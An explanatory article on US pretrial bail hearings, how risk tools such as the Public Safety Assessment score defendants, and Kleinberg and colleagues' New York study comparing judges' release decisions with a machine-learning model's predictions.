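# Algorithms as advisers to judges: Kleinberg and colleagues' study of jail-or-release decisions, and whether judges use such advice well

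## What does a judge decide at a bail hearing, and what does a risk tool add?

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. No court has yet convicted the defendant, so the judge may not use jail as a punishment. The decision rests largely on a forecast of whether the defendant, if released, would return to court and whether they would commit a crime in the meantime. Many courts now give the judge a risk tool, a formula that estimates these risks from facts about the defendant. In 2017 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that New York City could jail far fewer people, or see far fewer missed court dates, if release followed an algorithm's predictions. Judges still make the decision, so these gains depend on whether they act on the predictions.

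### The hearing

The mildest outcome of the pretrial release decision is release on recognisance, where the defendant only signs a promise to return. The harshest is detention until trial, where state law permits it. In between, the judge can set money bail, or release the defendant under conditions such as supervision, a curfew or electronic monitoring. Money bail takes several forms (Widgery 2020, *The Statutory Framework of Pretrial Release*). Some defendants post the full sum in cash, or a deposit, often 10%, and get the money back after the case if they have kept to the conditions. In most states they can instead pay a bail-bond company a non-refundable fee, usually no more than 15% of the bail.

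A defendant who cannot raise the money stays in jail, so a bail order can amount to a detention order. Writing as a criminal court judge in the Bronx, Zimmerman (2023) explained in his opinion *‘A Confusing Mess’* that New York judges must consider what a defendant can afford but may set bail higher than that. The defendant in that case, accused of firing a weapon at three people, could afford $1,200, which Zimmerman thought was clearly too little to make him return to court.

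Judges make these decisions quickly and with little information. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge received a police officer's sworn account of the incident, sometimes a few facts from the defence lawyer about the defendant's home, job and family, and sometimes more from the prosecutor about the arrest or the criminal record (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). In about three quarters of 1,891 cases there, the judge required only a signature. More than 10 million people a year go to jail after an arrest. According to *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, 2021), a first decision usually takes a few minutes.

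The decision made in those minutes matters a good deal to the defendant. The article *Public safety assessment* links pretrial detention to a higher chance of conviction, longer sentences and strain on families. Some of that link may arise because judges detain people who already face stronger cases. But detention can also lead directly to conviction. *Navigating Bail Reform in America*, from the think tank R Street Institute, notes that some defendants accept a plea deal solely to get out of jail, even while maintaining their innocence.

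### What the law lets the judge weigh

The debate is mainly about two risks, together called pretrial misconduct. A released defendant may miss a required court date, known as failure to appear (FTA), or commit a new crime before the case ends, which courts and researchers usually measure by a new arrest.

Kleinberg and colleagues' study used New York cases from 2008 to 2013, when the risk that a defendant would miss court was the only lawful ground for bail there. New York Criminal Procedure Law's *Application for recognizance or bail* (2010) required a judge with discretion to consider what control was "necessary to secure his court attendance". For that purpose, the judge weighed the defendant's character, employment, family ties, criminal record and past attendance, along with the strength of the evidence and the likely sentence. A federal digest of the study, the Bureau of Justice Assistance's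 *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, limits the flight-risk rule to non-felony cases, but the statute's wording covers any defendant.

Judges may consider the safety of the community in the federal courts and in every state except New York, according to Zimmerman. He also complained that New York's legislature had made its rule unclear, because it kept adding factors such as past gun use while insisting that bail served only to bring people back to court. A bill from January 2025 would have New York judges weigh public safety openly. It was in committee a year later, according to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker.

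State law also determines whether a judge may refuse bail altogether. Widgery found that 19 state constitutions entitle every defendant, except in capital cases, to have a court set conditions of release. Another 22 states have amended that right to allow detention without bail, typically for violent, sexual or repeat offences. The remaining nine have no such constitutional right.

### From recorded facts to a recommendation

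One risk tool is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the philanthropy Arnold Ventures created in 2013. An imaginary defendant it might assess is a 21-year-old man arrested for stealing a bicycle. He has a shoplifting charge pending, missed one hearing in that case last year, and served a month in jail for an earlier misdemeanour conviction.

Court staff look these facts up. Under Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), which comes from the initiative that helps courts use the PSA, only official adult records count. Staff must ignore his juvenile history and anything he reports in an interview. They then add up points for each of three outcomes, using the weights in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020):

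| Recorded fact | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 21 | – | 2 | – |
| Current charge not violent | – | – | 0 |
| Charge already pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No prior felony conviction | – | 0 | – |
| No prior violent conviction | – | 0 | 0 |
| One missed court date in past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| No older missed court date | 0 | – | – |
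| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |
| **Total points** | **4** | **9** | **2** |
| **Score** | **4 out of 6** | **6 out of 6** | **no violence flag** |

A dash means that the fact is not used in that column. No column includes the man's race, sex, job or family.

The tool's score estimates risk. Each locality then sets its own policy for turning scores into a recommended action, usually a grid with the FTA score on one side and the new-arrest score on the other. Under Boone County Adult Court Services' *Boone County, Missouri Release Conditions Matrix (RCM)*, the recommendation for the man in our example is release with reminders of court dates and a weekly check-in. Under the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*, the same scores lead to a detention hearing. If he were 23, he would not get the two points for age, his new-arrest score would fall to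 5, and the New Orleans recommendation would be release under intensive supervision.

The two places can therefore rate his risk identically and still give the judge opposite advice. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* recommends leaving detention out of the grid, because the law determines who is eligible for detention and the grid matters only once a judge has chosen release. According to the guide, someone with no record who faces a serious violent charge will score very low, so judges should also weigh the charge, what the lawyers and victims tell them, and the defendant's circumstances. A judge's departure from the recommendation is called an override.

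The PSA's arithmetic is simple, which is typical of risk tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk tools in criminal justice, that most deployed tools use older statistical methods rather than machine learning. The PSA's weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard technique for yes-or-no outcomes, with the results rounded to whole numbers. COMPAS, a commercial tool whose maker publishes little about its workings, also seems to behave much like a weighted sum. The only deployed machine-learning system Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify served Pennsylvania's parole board. They suggest that machine learning may add little when the inputs are a few facts such as age and prior arrests, since it gains most from rich material like images or text. Kleinberg and colleagues did use machine learning, but in a model they built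 for research.

Simple tools of this kind are common in 2026, though unevenly spread. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Implementing the PSA* lists four states that use the PSA throughout (Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah) and nearly 150 counties and cities elsewhere, three of which adopted it in 2026. In a January presentation to Hawaii's legislators, *Pretrial Information Briefing*, Petis (2026) listed the use of pretrial risk assessment as a feature of bail law in Hawaii and 23 other states. Not all of those laws require it. In 2020 Widgery found seven states that required courts to adopt or consider a tool in at least some cases, and eight more that only authorised or encouraged one.

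### How accurate are the tools?

Suppose 25 of 100 released defendants miss a court date. The base rate, the share of the whole group with that outcome, is 25%. (In Imai and colleagues' early Dane County data, the base rates were about 29% for failure to appear, 28% for new crime and 6% for new violent crime.) A tool puts 60 of the 100 defendants in a low-risk group with a predicted risk of 15%, and the other 40 in a high-risk group with a predicted risk of 40%. Nine people in the low-risk group and 16 in the high-risk group miss court.

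If the court reads "high risk" as a prediction that the defendant will not return, it makes 24 false positives, people who were expected to stay away but turn up. The nine absentees in the low-risk group are false negatives. The tool is right about 67 people in 100, which is worse than the 75 that anyone could get right by predicting that everybody returns. Accuracy is a poor measure when most defendants return. Moving the line between low and high risk to reduce one kind of error also increases the other, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that no data can settle where the line belongs. That depends on how many needless detentions one is willing to accept to prevent a missed hearing or a crime.

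Researchers therefore prefer two measures that need no such line. The first, calibration, is how closely predicted risks match what happens. The imaginary tool is perfectly calibrated, since 15% of the low group and 40% of the high group missed court, as predicted. New York City's tool also presents its results by group. According to the New York City Criminal Justice Agency's *Guide to Pretrial Release Assessment* (2026), every defendant starts with 25 points and loses some for each of eight factors. Among people released, 93 in 100 of those with 23 or 24 points made all their court dates, compared with 30 in 100 of those with three or fewer. The tool is calibrated if future defendants with the same scores return at those rates.

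The other measure, the area under the curve (AUC), shows how well the tool ranks defendants by risk. If one defendant who missed court and one who did not are picked at random, the AUC is the chance that the tool gave the absentee the higher risk, with a tie counting as half. The example contains 25 × 75 = 1,875 such pairs. In 16 × 51 = 816 of them, the absentee is in the high group and the other in the low group. In 843, both are in the same group. The AUC is therefore (816 + 843/2) / 1,875, or about 0.66. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. A tool can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If this one had predicted 30% and 80%, its AUC would be the same, but its risk estimates would be double the actual rates.

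Real tools perform at about the level of the imaginary one. *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial tools and called their predictive validity typically "good to excellent". Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the AUCs ran from 0.64 to 0.73, which means the tools ranked a random pair correctly about 64 to 73 times in 100. That is useful but leaves many mistakes. Very few validation studies report calibration. All these measures need outcomes, which courts observe only for people they release. The researchers who built the PSA started with 1.5 million cases but could use only about half, because in the rest the defendant had stayed in jail or the data were incomplete, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research.

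People draw opposite conclusions from such figures. The Pretrial Justice Institute, which had once promoted risk tools, turned against them in 2020 and called their output "very weak guesses about the future". Desmarais, Monahan and Austin replied that perfection is the wrong benchmark, since a judge without a tool has to guess too. They are right about the benchmark, but an AUC measured only for the tool cannot show whether it predicts better than judges do.

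### Three questions

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions that people often conflate when arguing about risk tools: whether the tool predicts misconduct, whether it does so better than a judge, and whether a judge decides better with the tool than without it.

In their notation, Y is the outcome and X is the recorded facts. The tool's prediction is f(X), so the same record always gets the same prediction. The judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε). U stands for unobservables, the things a judge sees and the tool does not, such as an expression of remorse. ε stands for noise, such as the judge's tiredness, which sways the prediction without improving it. A defendant's demeanour in court could be either, and the judge has no easy way to tell which. The first question is how close f(X) comes to Y. The second is whether f or g comes closer. The third compares decisions, and a judge's decision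 may also reflect aims other than prediction.

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. A tool with an AUC reliably above 0.5 has some predictive power, but judges who make good use of U might predict better. A tool that predicts better than judges will not improve their decisions if they ignore it, and it could do harm if they follow it where it is wrong and overrule it where it is right. A tool that predicts somewhat worse than judges could still improve their decisions if it errs on different cases and they can tell when to follow it.

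The hope that a person and a machine will do better together than either would alone has been called "human-machine symbiosis", a later form of the title of J. C. R. Licklider's 1960 essay *Man-Computer Symbiosis*. Licklider, an American psychologist, envisioned people setting the goals and evaluating the results while computers did the routine work in between. In 2019, Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues applied the idea to bail in an experiment on how people use a machine's advice about defendants.

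## How did Kleinberg and colleagues compare judges with an algorithm?

A judge who releases a defendant doesn't record how risky they thought the release was, and nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court. To compare judges' forecasts with an algorithm's, Kleinberg and colleagues therefore had to infer the forecasts from the judges' decisions. They could do this because some New York judges jail far more people than others who hear similar cases.

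### Decisions that need only a forecast

The bail study was part of a wider argument about what data can do for policy. Economists who work on policy usually look for causes, such as whether a scholarship changes who goes to college. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) argued in *Prediction Policy Problems* that many decisions do not depend on a causal estimate. They imagined one official deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought, and another who sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella to work. The first needs to know whether dancing causes rain, but the second only needs to know how likely rain is, because the umbrella will not affect the weather.

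They put this into a formula. Let Y be the outcome (rain), X₀ the choice (the dance or the umbrella) and π the payoff, which depends on both. The value of doing a little more of X₀ is

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The first term on the right is the direct benefit of the choice. It depends on Y, since an umbrella is worth carrying only if it rains, so calculating it requires a forecast of Y. The second term is the benefit that comes from changing Y, which requires a causal estimate. The second term is zero for the umbrella, and the first term is zero for the rain dance.

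Forecasting also calls for different statistics. Ordinary regression aims for weights that are right on average, however imprecise they are. Suppose it gives one factor a weight of 1 ± 0.001 and another a weight of 4 ± 10. The true second weight could easily be zero, and a forecast that uses 4 may well do worse than one that leaves the factor out. Machine-learning methods make that trade deliberately. They look for the function f that minimises

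Σ(y − f(x))² + λR(f)

The first part is the error on the cases used to fit the function. R(f) is a penalty on functions that change too much from one sample to the next, and λ sets how heavy the penalty is. Researchers try several values of λ and choose the one that forecasts best on data they held back. The drawback is that they can learn little from the resulting weights about what causes what.

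The 2015 paper's main example was hip and knee replacement. Patients go through months of pain and recovery before they benefit, so the surgery helps only those who live long enough. Kleinberg and colleagues studied 98,090 patients on Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, who had such an operation in 2010. About 4% died between one and twelve months later. Among the 1% of patients that the model rated riskiest, using only insurance claims from before the surgery, about 44% died in that period. We don't need to know what caused the deaths to see that many of those operations were futile.

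The same paper named bail as another case. Jail affects whether a defendant misses court, but that effect is already known, because a jailed defendant cannot stay away. The judge does not know how the defendant would behave if free.

### Why bail and not sentencing

Sentencing, like bail, involves prediction, because courts care whether a convicted person will offend again. Researchers can predict that to some extent, but a sentence also serves to punish and deter, and a judge may take account of remorse. None of these other considerations appears in the data. In their bail study, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg and colleagues wrote that it would be foolish to claim they could improve sentencing just because they could predict reoffending.

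Kleinberg and colleagues called this danger omitted payoff bias, which means judging a decision by one outcome when the person deciding rightly cares about others too. Suppose one defendant has a 30% chance of missing court, and another, the only carer for two small children, has a 35% chance. A judge might release the carer and jail the other defendant without necessarily misjudging either one's risk, but an analyst who counted only missed court dates would record a mistake. This differs from the problem economists usually worry about, in which an omitted variable distorts an estimate of cause and effect because it is correlated with the outcome. An omitted payoff can make the conclusion about a decision wrong even when the forecast is accurate.

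The problem is smaller in bail decisions because the law limits which aims a judge may pursue. In New York at the time, the only permitted aim was getting the defendant back to court, so the team could train the model on failure to appear alone. Judges may still quietly give weight to violence, and Kleinberg and colleagues checked for that and for racial disparities among the people jailed. They had no data on defendants' jobs or families. Judges may also consider their own position. An article in Inquest, an online magazine about mass incarceration, suggests that reputational risk helps to explain why New York judges who used to be prosecutors or police officers are stricter in violent felony cases.

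The same article reports that in 2020 New York made release mandatory for nearly all misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, so judges there no longer make many of the decisions that the study examined.

### The data and the model

Kleinberg and colleagues began with 1,460,462 New York City cases from November 2008 to November 2013. They excluded the many cases in which no judge had faced a release decision, because the police had issued a ticket to appear later or the case had ended at the first hearing, which left 758,027. They put 203,338 of these in a "lock box" so that, for the final version of the paper, they could test their method on cases they had not used while refining it. The results in the 2017 working paper come from the other 554,689.

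Judges released 73.6% of these defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date. The judges clearly took past records into account. Defendants they jailed had previously missed court an average of 4.3 times, compared with 1.3 times for those they released.

The algorithm used the most serious current charge, the criminal record, past missed court dates, age, and details such as the borough and month of the arrest. It did not use race or any demographic fact other than age. The judge could see all the charges, hear the lawyers and look at the defendant. New York judges also had a recommendation from a six-item checklist, which included whether the defendant had a phone and whether they expected anyone to come to court to support them. The study therefore compared the algorithm with judges who already had a simple risk tool, though they seem to have given it only modest weight.

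Judges often set money bail, which involves guessing both how risky the defendant is and how much they can pay. Kleinberg and colleagues simplified this to whether the defendant got out. Someone who posted bail counts as released, even if the judge had hoped the amount would keep them in jail.

Their model was a set of gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts defendants through a series of yes-or-no splits. The first might be on whether the defendant has ever missed court, the next on whether they are under 25, and so on until each small group has its own predicted risk. Boosting builds many shallow trees in sequence, fits each new one to the errors of those before it, and adds up their predictions. This lets the effect of one fact depend on others, such as when an old missed court date means more for a young defendant than for an older one, without the researchers having to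 specify such combinations in advance.

To fit the trees, the team needed a measure of how wrong a forecast is. They used the Bernoulli loss. Here y is 1 if the defendant missed court and 0 if not, and m(x) is the predicted risk for a defendant with recorded facts x:

L = −[y log m(x) + (1 − y) log(1 − m(x))]

If the model predicts a 20% risk that a defendant will fail to appear, the loss is 0.22 if the defendant returns to court and 1.61 if not. Predicting a 1% risk for someone who then fails to appear gives a loss of 4.61, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. Over many defendants, the loss is smallest when the predicted risk equals the true rate, so a model fitted this way tends to produce usable probabilities as well as a ranking.

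A model with enough trees could reproduce the quirks of its training data and then predict poorly on new cases. To guard against this, the team split their 443,751 training cases into five parts. They fitted the model on four parts and checked it on the fifth, repeated this so that each part was left out once, and kept the settings that did best on the cases left out. They then tested the finished model on another 110,938 cases that they had not used to build it.

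Dyevre and Shahvaroughi doubt that machine learning adds much to older statistical methods when a tool uses only a few facts. Kleinberg and colleagues used about fifty variables, and their gain in accuracy from machine learning was greatest for the riskiest defendants, whom a judge would most want to identify. Their decision trees and a logistic regression agreed on 73% of the riskiest quarter of defendants, but on only 31% of the riskiest hundredth. Among released defendants whom only one method had placed in that top hundredth, 54% of those chosen by the trees missed court, compared with 40% of those chosen by the regression.

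### Why a good AUC is not enough

The model had an AUC of 0.707 on the released defendants in the test set. This is within the range that reviewers have found for ordinary pretrial tools, though those tools were tested on other groups of defendants. Any advantage the algorithm has over judges does not come from an unusually high AUC.

Kleinberg and colleagues went further and argued that the AUC gives no information about whether the algorithm could improve decisions. In their notation, the algorithm's prediction is m(x), which depends only on the recorded facts x. The judge's prediction is h(x, z), where z is everything that affects the judge but is missing from the data. (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi split z into useful unobservables, U, and noise, ε.) The judge releases a defendant when h(x, z) is below some threshold h*. Because nobody can observe h, only the decision, the team had to assume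 that judges release defendants in order of the risk they see in them, lowest first.

The AUC measures how well m(x) matches what defendants did, but whether following m(x) improves decisions depends on how it compares with h(x, z). Imagine a court with 100 defendants, 30 of whom would miss court if released, and room to jail half of them. A tool puts 50 in a low-risk group, where 10 would miss court, and 50 in a high-risk group, where 20 would. Its AUC is 0.62, however good the judge is. If the judge had been releasing people at random, about 15 of the 50 released would have missed court, and following the tool would cut that to 10. If the judge could tell exactly who would miss court, none of the 50 released would have done so, and following the tool would raise the number to 10.

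### Outcomes that nobody sees

A direct comparison would rank all the defendants by their predicted risk, m(x), release the least risky, and count how many missed court. But the judges had jailed some of those people, so their outcomes, which machine-learning researchers call labels, do not exist. This is called the selective labels problem because the judges' decisions determined which labels are missing.

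Kleinberg and colleagues illustrated this problem with gang tattoos, which a judge can see and the algorithm cannot. In a group of 100 young defendants with identical records, 8 of the 80 without a tattoo would miss court, as would 12 of the 20 with one. The judges release the 80 and jail the 20. The data show that 10% of the released defendants missed court, so someone who doesn't know about the tattoos might conclude that the judges jailed 20 equally low-risk people for no reason. Releasing all 100 would seem to lead to 10 missed court dates, but it would actually lead to 20.

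The same problem arises wherever past choices determine which results anyone can see. A film service knows what people thought of the films they chose to watch, but has to guess what they would have thought of the rest. For decades before the bail study, psychologists had compared experts with statistical formulas, and the formulas often did better. But the psychologists largely ignored the problem of selective labels, for example by looking only at job applicants whom an employer had hired. Kleinberg and colleagues considered this earlier work visionary, but found it hard to judge how far to trust its statistics.

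The problem arises only when the algorithm would release someone whom the judge jailed, because researchers must then guess whether that person would have missed court. If the algorithm would jail someone whom the judge released, the data already record whether that person missed court, and jailing them would have prevented any absence. A comparison in which the algorithm only adds to the judges' detentions therefore requires no guessing.

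Missing labels may also make the model worse, since the team can train it only on people whom judges released. But as long as the team tests the model against real outcomes, a poorly trained model does worse in the comparison, so the result understates what a better one could do.

### Whom did the judges release?

Before comparing judges with one another, the team compared their decisions with defendants' predicted risk. Most defendants had a low predicted risk, and judges released over 90% of them. The release rate fell as predicted risk rose, so judges and the algorithm partly agreed. If they had agreed completely, judges would have released everyone below some level of predicted risk and nobody above it. Instead, the release rate flattened out among the riskiest defendants, and judges released 48.5% of the riskiest 1%.

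The model had predicted that 62.6% of the people judges released from that group would miss court, and 56.3% did. The prediction was somewhat too high, but these defendants were still almost four times as likely to miss court as the average released defendant. Across the rest of the range of predicted risk, predicted and actual rates matched closely.

This looks bad for the judges, and two innocent explanations do not fully account for it. The main reason cannot be that judges meant to hold these defendants but set bail too low, because among people released on only a promise to return, the riskiest 1% missed court 59.2% of the time. If each judge had a clear cut-off but the cut-offs varied, that would fit only if some judges released nearly everybody and others almost nobody, and judges did not differ that much.

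Judges may also have thought jail so harmful that they used it only for defendants they considered even more likely to miss court, and this possibility is harder to exclude. A judge who released someone with a 56% risk may have reserved jail for someone with a 90% risk, identified from information outside the file. In that case, the judges would have ranked defendants correctly but set a high threshold for detention. Distinguishing a high threshold from a poor ranking requires knowing how risky the jailed defendants were, which is impossible to observe within a single judge's caseload.

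### Contraction, step by step

Strict judges jail some kinds of defendants whom lenient judges release, so the lenient judges' cases show how such defendants behave when free. This works only if the two sets of judges see similar defendants. New York does not assign cases by lottery, but which judge a defendant gets depends largely on who is sitting that day. The team therefore grouped cases by borough, courthouse, year, month and day of the week. For example, they compared cases from one Monday in a Brooklyn courthouse in February 2009 with cases from other Mondays there that month. They used the 577 groups that had at least five judges, which contained about 314,000 cases.

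To check that lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants, Kleinberg and colleagues used each defendant's background to predict their chance of missing court, then tested whether this predicted risk varied with the judge's leniency. They also shuffled the leniency labels at random 1,000 times within each group. Predicted risk varied with the real labels no more than it typically did with the shuffled ones. The check covers only recorded facts, but if lenient and strict judges saw defendants who were equally risky by those facts, the defendants were probably similar in unrecorded risk too.

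Next they ranked the judges in each group by release rate and divided the cases into five leniency bands, or quintiles. Judges in the most lenient band released 82.9% of defendants, and those in the other four released about 76%, 73%, 69% and 61%. For contraction, they started with the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released and counted more of them as jailed, starting with the highest predicted risk, until the release rate fell to that of a stricter band. They could then compare the number who missed court under this rule with the number who missed court under the stricter judges.

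The working paper explains the idea with two judges who release 90% and 80% of defendants. Suppose each hears 1,000 similar people and the predictions are accurate:

| Predicted risk | Defendants | Lenient judge releases | Strict judge releases | Contraction releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 560 | 510 | 560 |
| 20% | 300 | 280 | 250 | 240 |
| 50% | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| **Total released** | **1,000 heard** | **900** | **800** | **800** |
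| **Missed court** | | **142** | **121** | **104** |

The strict judge jails 100 more people than the lenient one, including 50 from the low-risk group, and prevents 21 missed court dates. Contraction also jails 100 more people, starting with the 60 high-risk defendants whom the lenient judge released and then adding 40 from the middle group, which prevents 38 missed court dates. Jailing just 42 of the high-risk defendants would have matched the strict judge's 21. The lenient judge released all of these defendants, so no outcome has to be guessed.

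The strict judge in this example picks no better than chance within each risk group. A real judge might do much better by noticing something in court that distinguishes the defendants who will run. Fewer of the people that judge released would then miss court, so the comparison would give the judge credit for knowing something the algorithm does not. For example, only 170 of the 1,000 defendants would miss court if released, so a judge who could identify them perfectly would include them all among the 200 jailed, and nobody released would miss court.

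### What contraction showed

To get from the most lenient judges' release rate to that of the second band takes another 6.6 detentions per 100 defendants. All of these could have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants. (The range has to be wider than 6.6% because the lenient judges had already jailed many of the people in it.) In fact only 2.2 of the 6.6, or 33.2%, came from there. The rest were spread over the whole range of risk, so judges were jailing low-risk people while riskier ones went home. The other bands followed the same pattern, according to Kleinberg and colleagues:

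| Leniency band | Extra detentions per 100 defendants | Riskiest group that could supply them all | Share that came from that group | Fall in missed court dates under the judges | Fall from the same number of detentions by predicted risk | Extra detentions by predicted risk that match the judges' fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 6.6 | 12.0% | 33.2% | 9.9% | 20.1% | 2.8 |
| Third | 9.6 | 14.1% | 29.8% | 13.7% | 26.9% | 4.2 |
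| Fourth | 13.5 | 18.6% | 31.8% | 20.6% | 34.9% | 6.8 |
| Strictest | 22.3 | 28.5% | 39.6% | 30.7% | 49.8% | 11.2 |

All the figures are relative to the most lenient judges. In each band, jailing defendants by predicted risk would have prevented as many missed court dates as the stricter judges did, with about half as many extra detentions or fewer. The judges did better than jailing defendants at random, but that is a low standard because random jailing also prevents some missed court dates.

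Strict judges' extra detentions prevented far fewer missed court dates than the algorithm's would have. If these judges had ranked defendants well and simply had a lower bar for detention, their extra detentions should have prevented at least as many. This is the main evidence that judges misrank defendants, and it doesn't require assuming how people in jail would have behaved. The paper's more famous estimate is that following predicted risk could cut missed court dates by about a quarter with no more people in jail. That estimate depends on such an assumption because it involves releasing people whom judges had jailed.

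Describing judges as lenient or strict assumes that they can be ranked on a single scale. Stevenson (2016) studied 331,615 criminal cases in Philadelphia and found that a shoplifting defendant was 30 percentage points more likely to be detained by the magistrate strictest on shoplifting than by the one most lenient on it. Her analysis allowed each magistrate's preferences to vary with the offence, the criminal record and the defendant's race and gender, because a single ranking would have missed much of the variation. If New York judges are similar, a judge who is lenient overall may be tough on certain charges. The "extra" detentions in the table would then be the number of people whom only the strict judges would jail minus the number whom only the lenient judges would jail.

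This makes the 33.2% harder to interpret, but it does not invalidate the comparison of outcomes, which requires only similar caseloads and a count of who missed court. Kleinberg and colleagues also found no level of predicted risk at which stricter judges released more people than lenient ones. That suggests judges broadly agree on how the recorded facts bear on risk, though they could still disagree about particular charges in ways that average out within a risk level.

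### Were the lenient judges simply better?

Contraction starts with the defendants released by the lenient judges, who had already jailed 17% of their defendants. A sceptic could object that if these judges were unusually good at assessing people in court, the defendants they released would be safer than their records indicated, and some of the algorithm's apparent advantage would come from the judges' skill.

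The team used a small model to illustrate the worry that two judges could release defendants who look identical on paper but differ in risk. In the model, a defendant's risk of missing court is αx + βz, where x is a recorded fact, z is something only the judge can see, and each is either 0 or 1. Suppose that α = 0.2, β = 0.4, and half of the defendants with x = 1 also have z = 1. Among the defendants with x = 1, a lenient judge who reads z perfectly releases only those with z = 0, and 20% of them miss court. A strict judge who cannot read z releases some of each, and 40% miss court.

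In the model, an algorithm trained only on the lenient judges' released defendants would learn a risk of 20% and badly underestimate how many of the strict judge's released defendants miss court. To test for this, Kleinberg and colleagues trained such an algorithm and applied it to the people released by each of the four stricter bands of judges. Its predictions were close to the actual rates in every band and across the range of risk, so the most lenient judges did not seem to have a special skill in choosing whom to release.

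A second check compared each judge with themselves. The same judge often releases more people in some courthouses or months than in others. The team reasoned that if judges make good use of what they see, people released in a judge's more lenient spells should miss court less often than their records predict. They estimated

y = γ₀ + γ₁m(x) + γ₂(release rate in this spell − the judge's overall release rate)

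and expected γ₂ to be negative if the judges had such skill. It came out at 0.012, with a standard error of 0.012, so it was indistinguishable from zero. This check is less convincing than the first. Skill could just as well make γ₂ positive, because a judge who lowers the bar for release starts letting out people who looked worse in court. An estimate near zero counts against either effect on its own, but the two could also cancel out.

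### A model of the judges themselves

Judges see everything in the file and more, yet they rank defendants less accurately than an algorithm that has only the file. They might give the recorded facts the wrong weight, or the additional information might mislead them. To separate these explanations, Kleinberg and colleagues trained another model on the same facts to predict what the judge would do, without using any information about who had missed court.

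Kleinberg and colleagues call their model of the judges' decisions the predicted judge, written Ĵ(x). It gives the probability that a defendant with a certain record goes to jail. In effect, it copies the judges' habits and leaves out whatever made them treat two people with the same record differently. For example, if judges generally give too little weight to missed court dates, the model does too, but if a judge jails one man because he would not make eye contact, the model leaves that reason out.

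In the paper's terms, the copy represents the average of h(x, z) over all defendants with the same x. Because the copy leaves out z, its forecasts should be worse than the judges' if z mostly helps them, and better if z mostly misleads them.

The copy did better than the judges themselves. The team again started with the people released by the most lenient judges, but this time jailed those whom the copy predicted judges were most likely to jail. Judges in the second most lenient band had reduced missed court dates by 9.9% with 6.6 extra detentions per 100 defendants. The copy achieved the same reduction with 4.7 extra detentions, or a 13.4% reduction with 6.6. With as many detentions as the strictest band, it achieved a 39.9% reduction, compared with the judges' 30.7%. Kleinberg and colleagues describe the copy as getting roughly halfway from the judges to the algorithm. That is about right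 when measured by the detentions needed for a given result, but when measured by the missed court dates prevented with a given number of detentions, the copy gets between a third and a half of the way. The remaining gap reflects how judges weigh the recorded facts, and the team thought judges gave too little weight to the prior record.

A model trained on many judges has an unfair advantage, because averaging many people's opinions tends to remove their individual errors. The team therefore built separate models of individual judges, using only those who had heard at least 5,000 cases. Each of these models also did better than the real judges in the stricter bands. The predicted judge also did better than the real judges in a national dataset of felony cases.

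The copy also showed that judges had most difficulty with the defendants at the highest risk of missing court. These defendants' predicted chance of jail varied widely, and some had records that judges typically treat as low-risk. Judges treated low-risk defendants consistently, and nearly all of them had a low predicted chance of jail. Research on schools has found a different pattern among head teachers, who can pick out their best and worst teachers but have trouble telling the others apart.

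Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that judges respond to noise as if it were signal. They cite research suggesting that people give too much weight to vivid personal impressions, such as eye contact, and too little to more informative facts about past behaviour. This may well happen at bail hearings, but their data cannot show it directly. Their variable z covers everything the file leaves out, including the judge's tiredness or a hurried morning. A model that imitated a judge consistently would also outperform a judge who never looked at the defendant but whose standards drifted from one case to the next. The remedy depends on the cause, since a judge misled by demeanour might do better with less contact, while an erratic one mainly needs consistency.

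Omitted payoffs could also contribute. A judge might release a risky defendant because jail would leave two children without a carer. The copy has no data on the children, so it jails the defendant. It then scores better on missed court dates, even though its forecast was no better.

Even as the team interprets it, the result describes the average judge. By this measure, what judges consider beyond the file makes their decisions worse on balance, but some of it may still be useful, and some judges may be able to tell which part. Later studies of overrides have found some judges who seem to use private information well.

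## How much could better prediction gain, and do the estimates hold up?

If judges misrank defendants by risk, a court that followed a better ranking could jail fewer people or have more defendants return to court. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated the possible gains by simulating two policies. Under the first, a judge about to release a high-risk defendant would get a warning. Under the second, an algorithm would rank every defendant by predicted risk and recommend whom to release. In the New York results they published in 2018, the second policy could cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more failures to appear. The study calls these failures to appear "crime." The 2017 working paper gives almost the same totals and breaks them down in more detail.

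### A warning or a full ranking

In the working paper, Kleinberg and colleagues compared the warning to a car's "driver assist", which alerts a driver drifting out of lane. The tool would warn judges only when they were about to release someone whose predicted risk was above a set threshold. Like contraction, this policy could only jail more people, all of whom judges had released, so the data already show how they behaved when free. Jailing one more defendant in every 100, starting with the riskiest, would cut missed court dates by nearly 5%.

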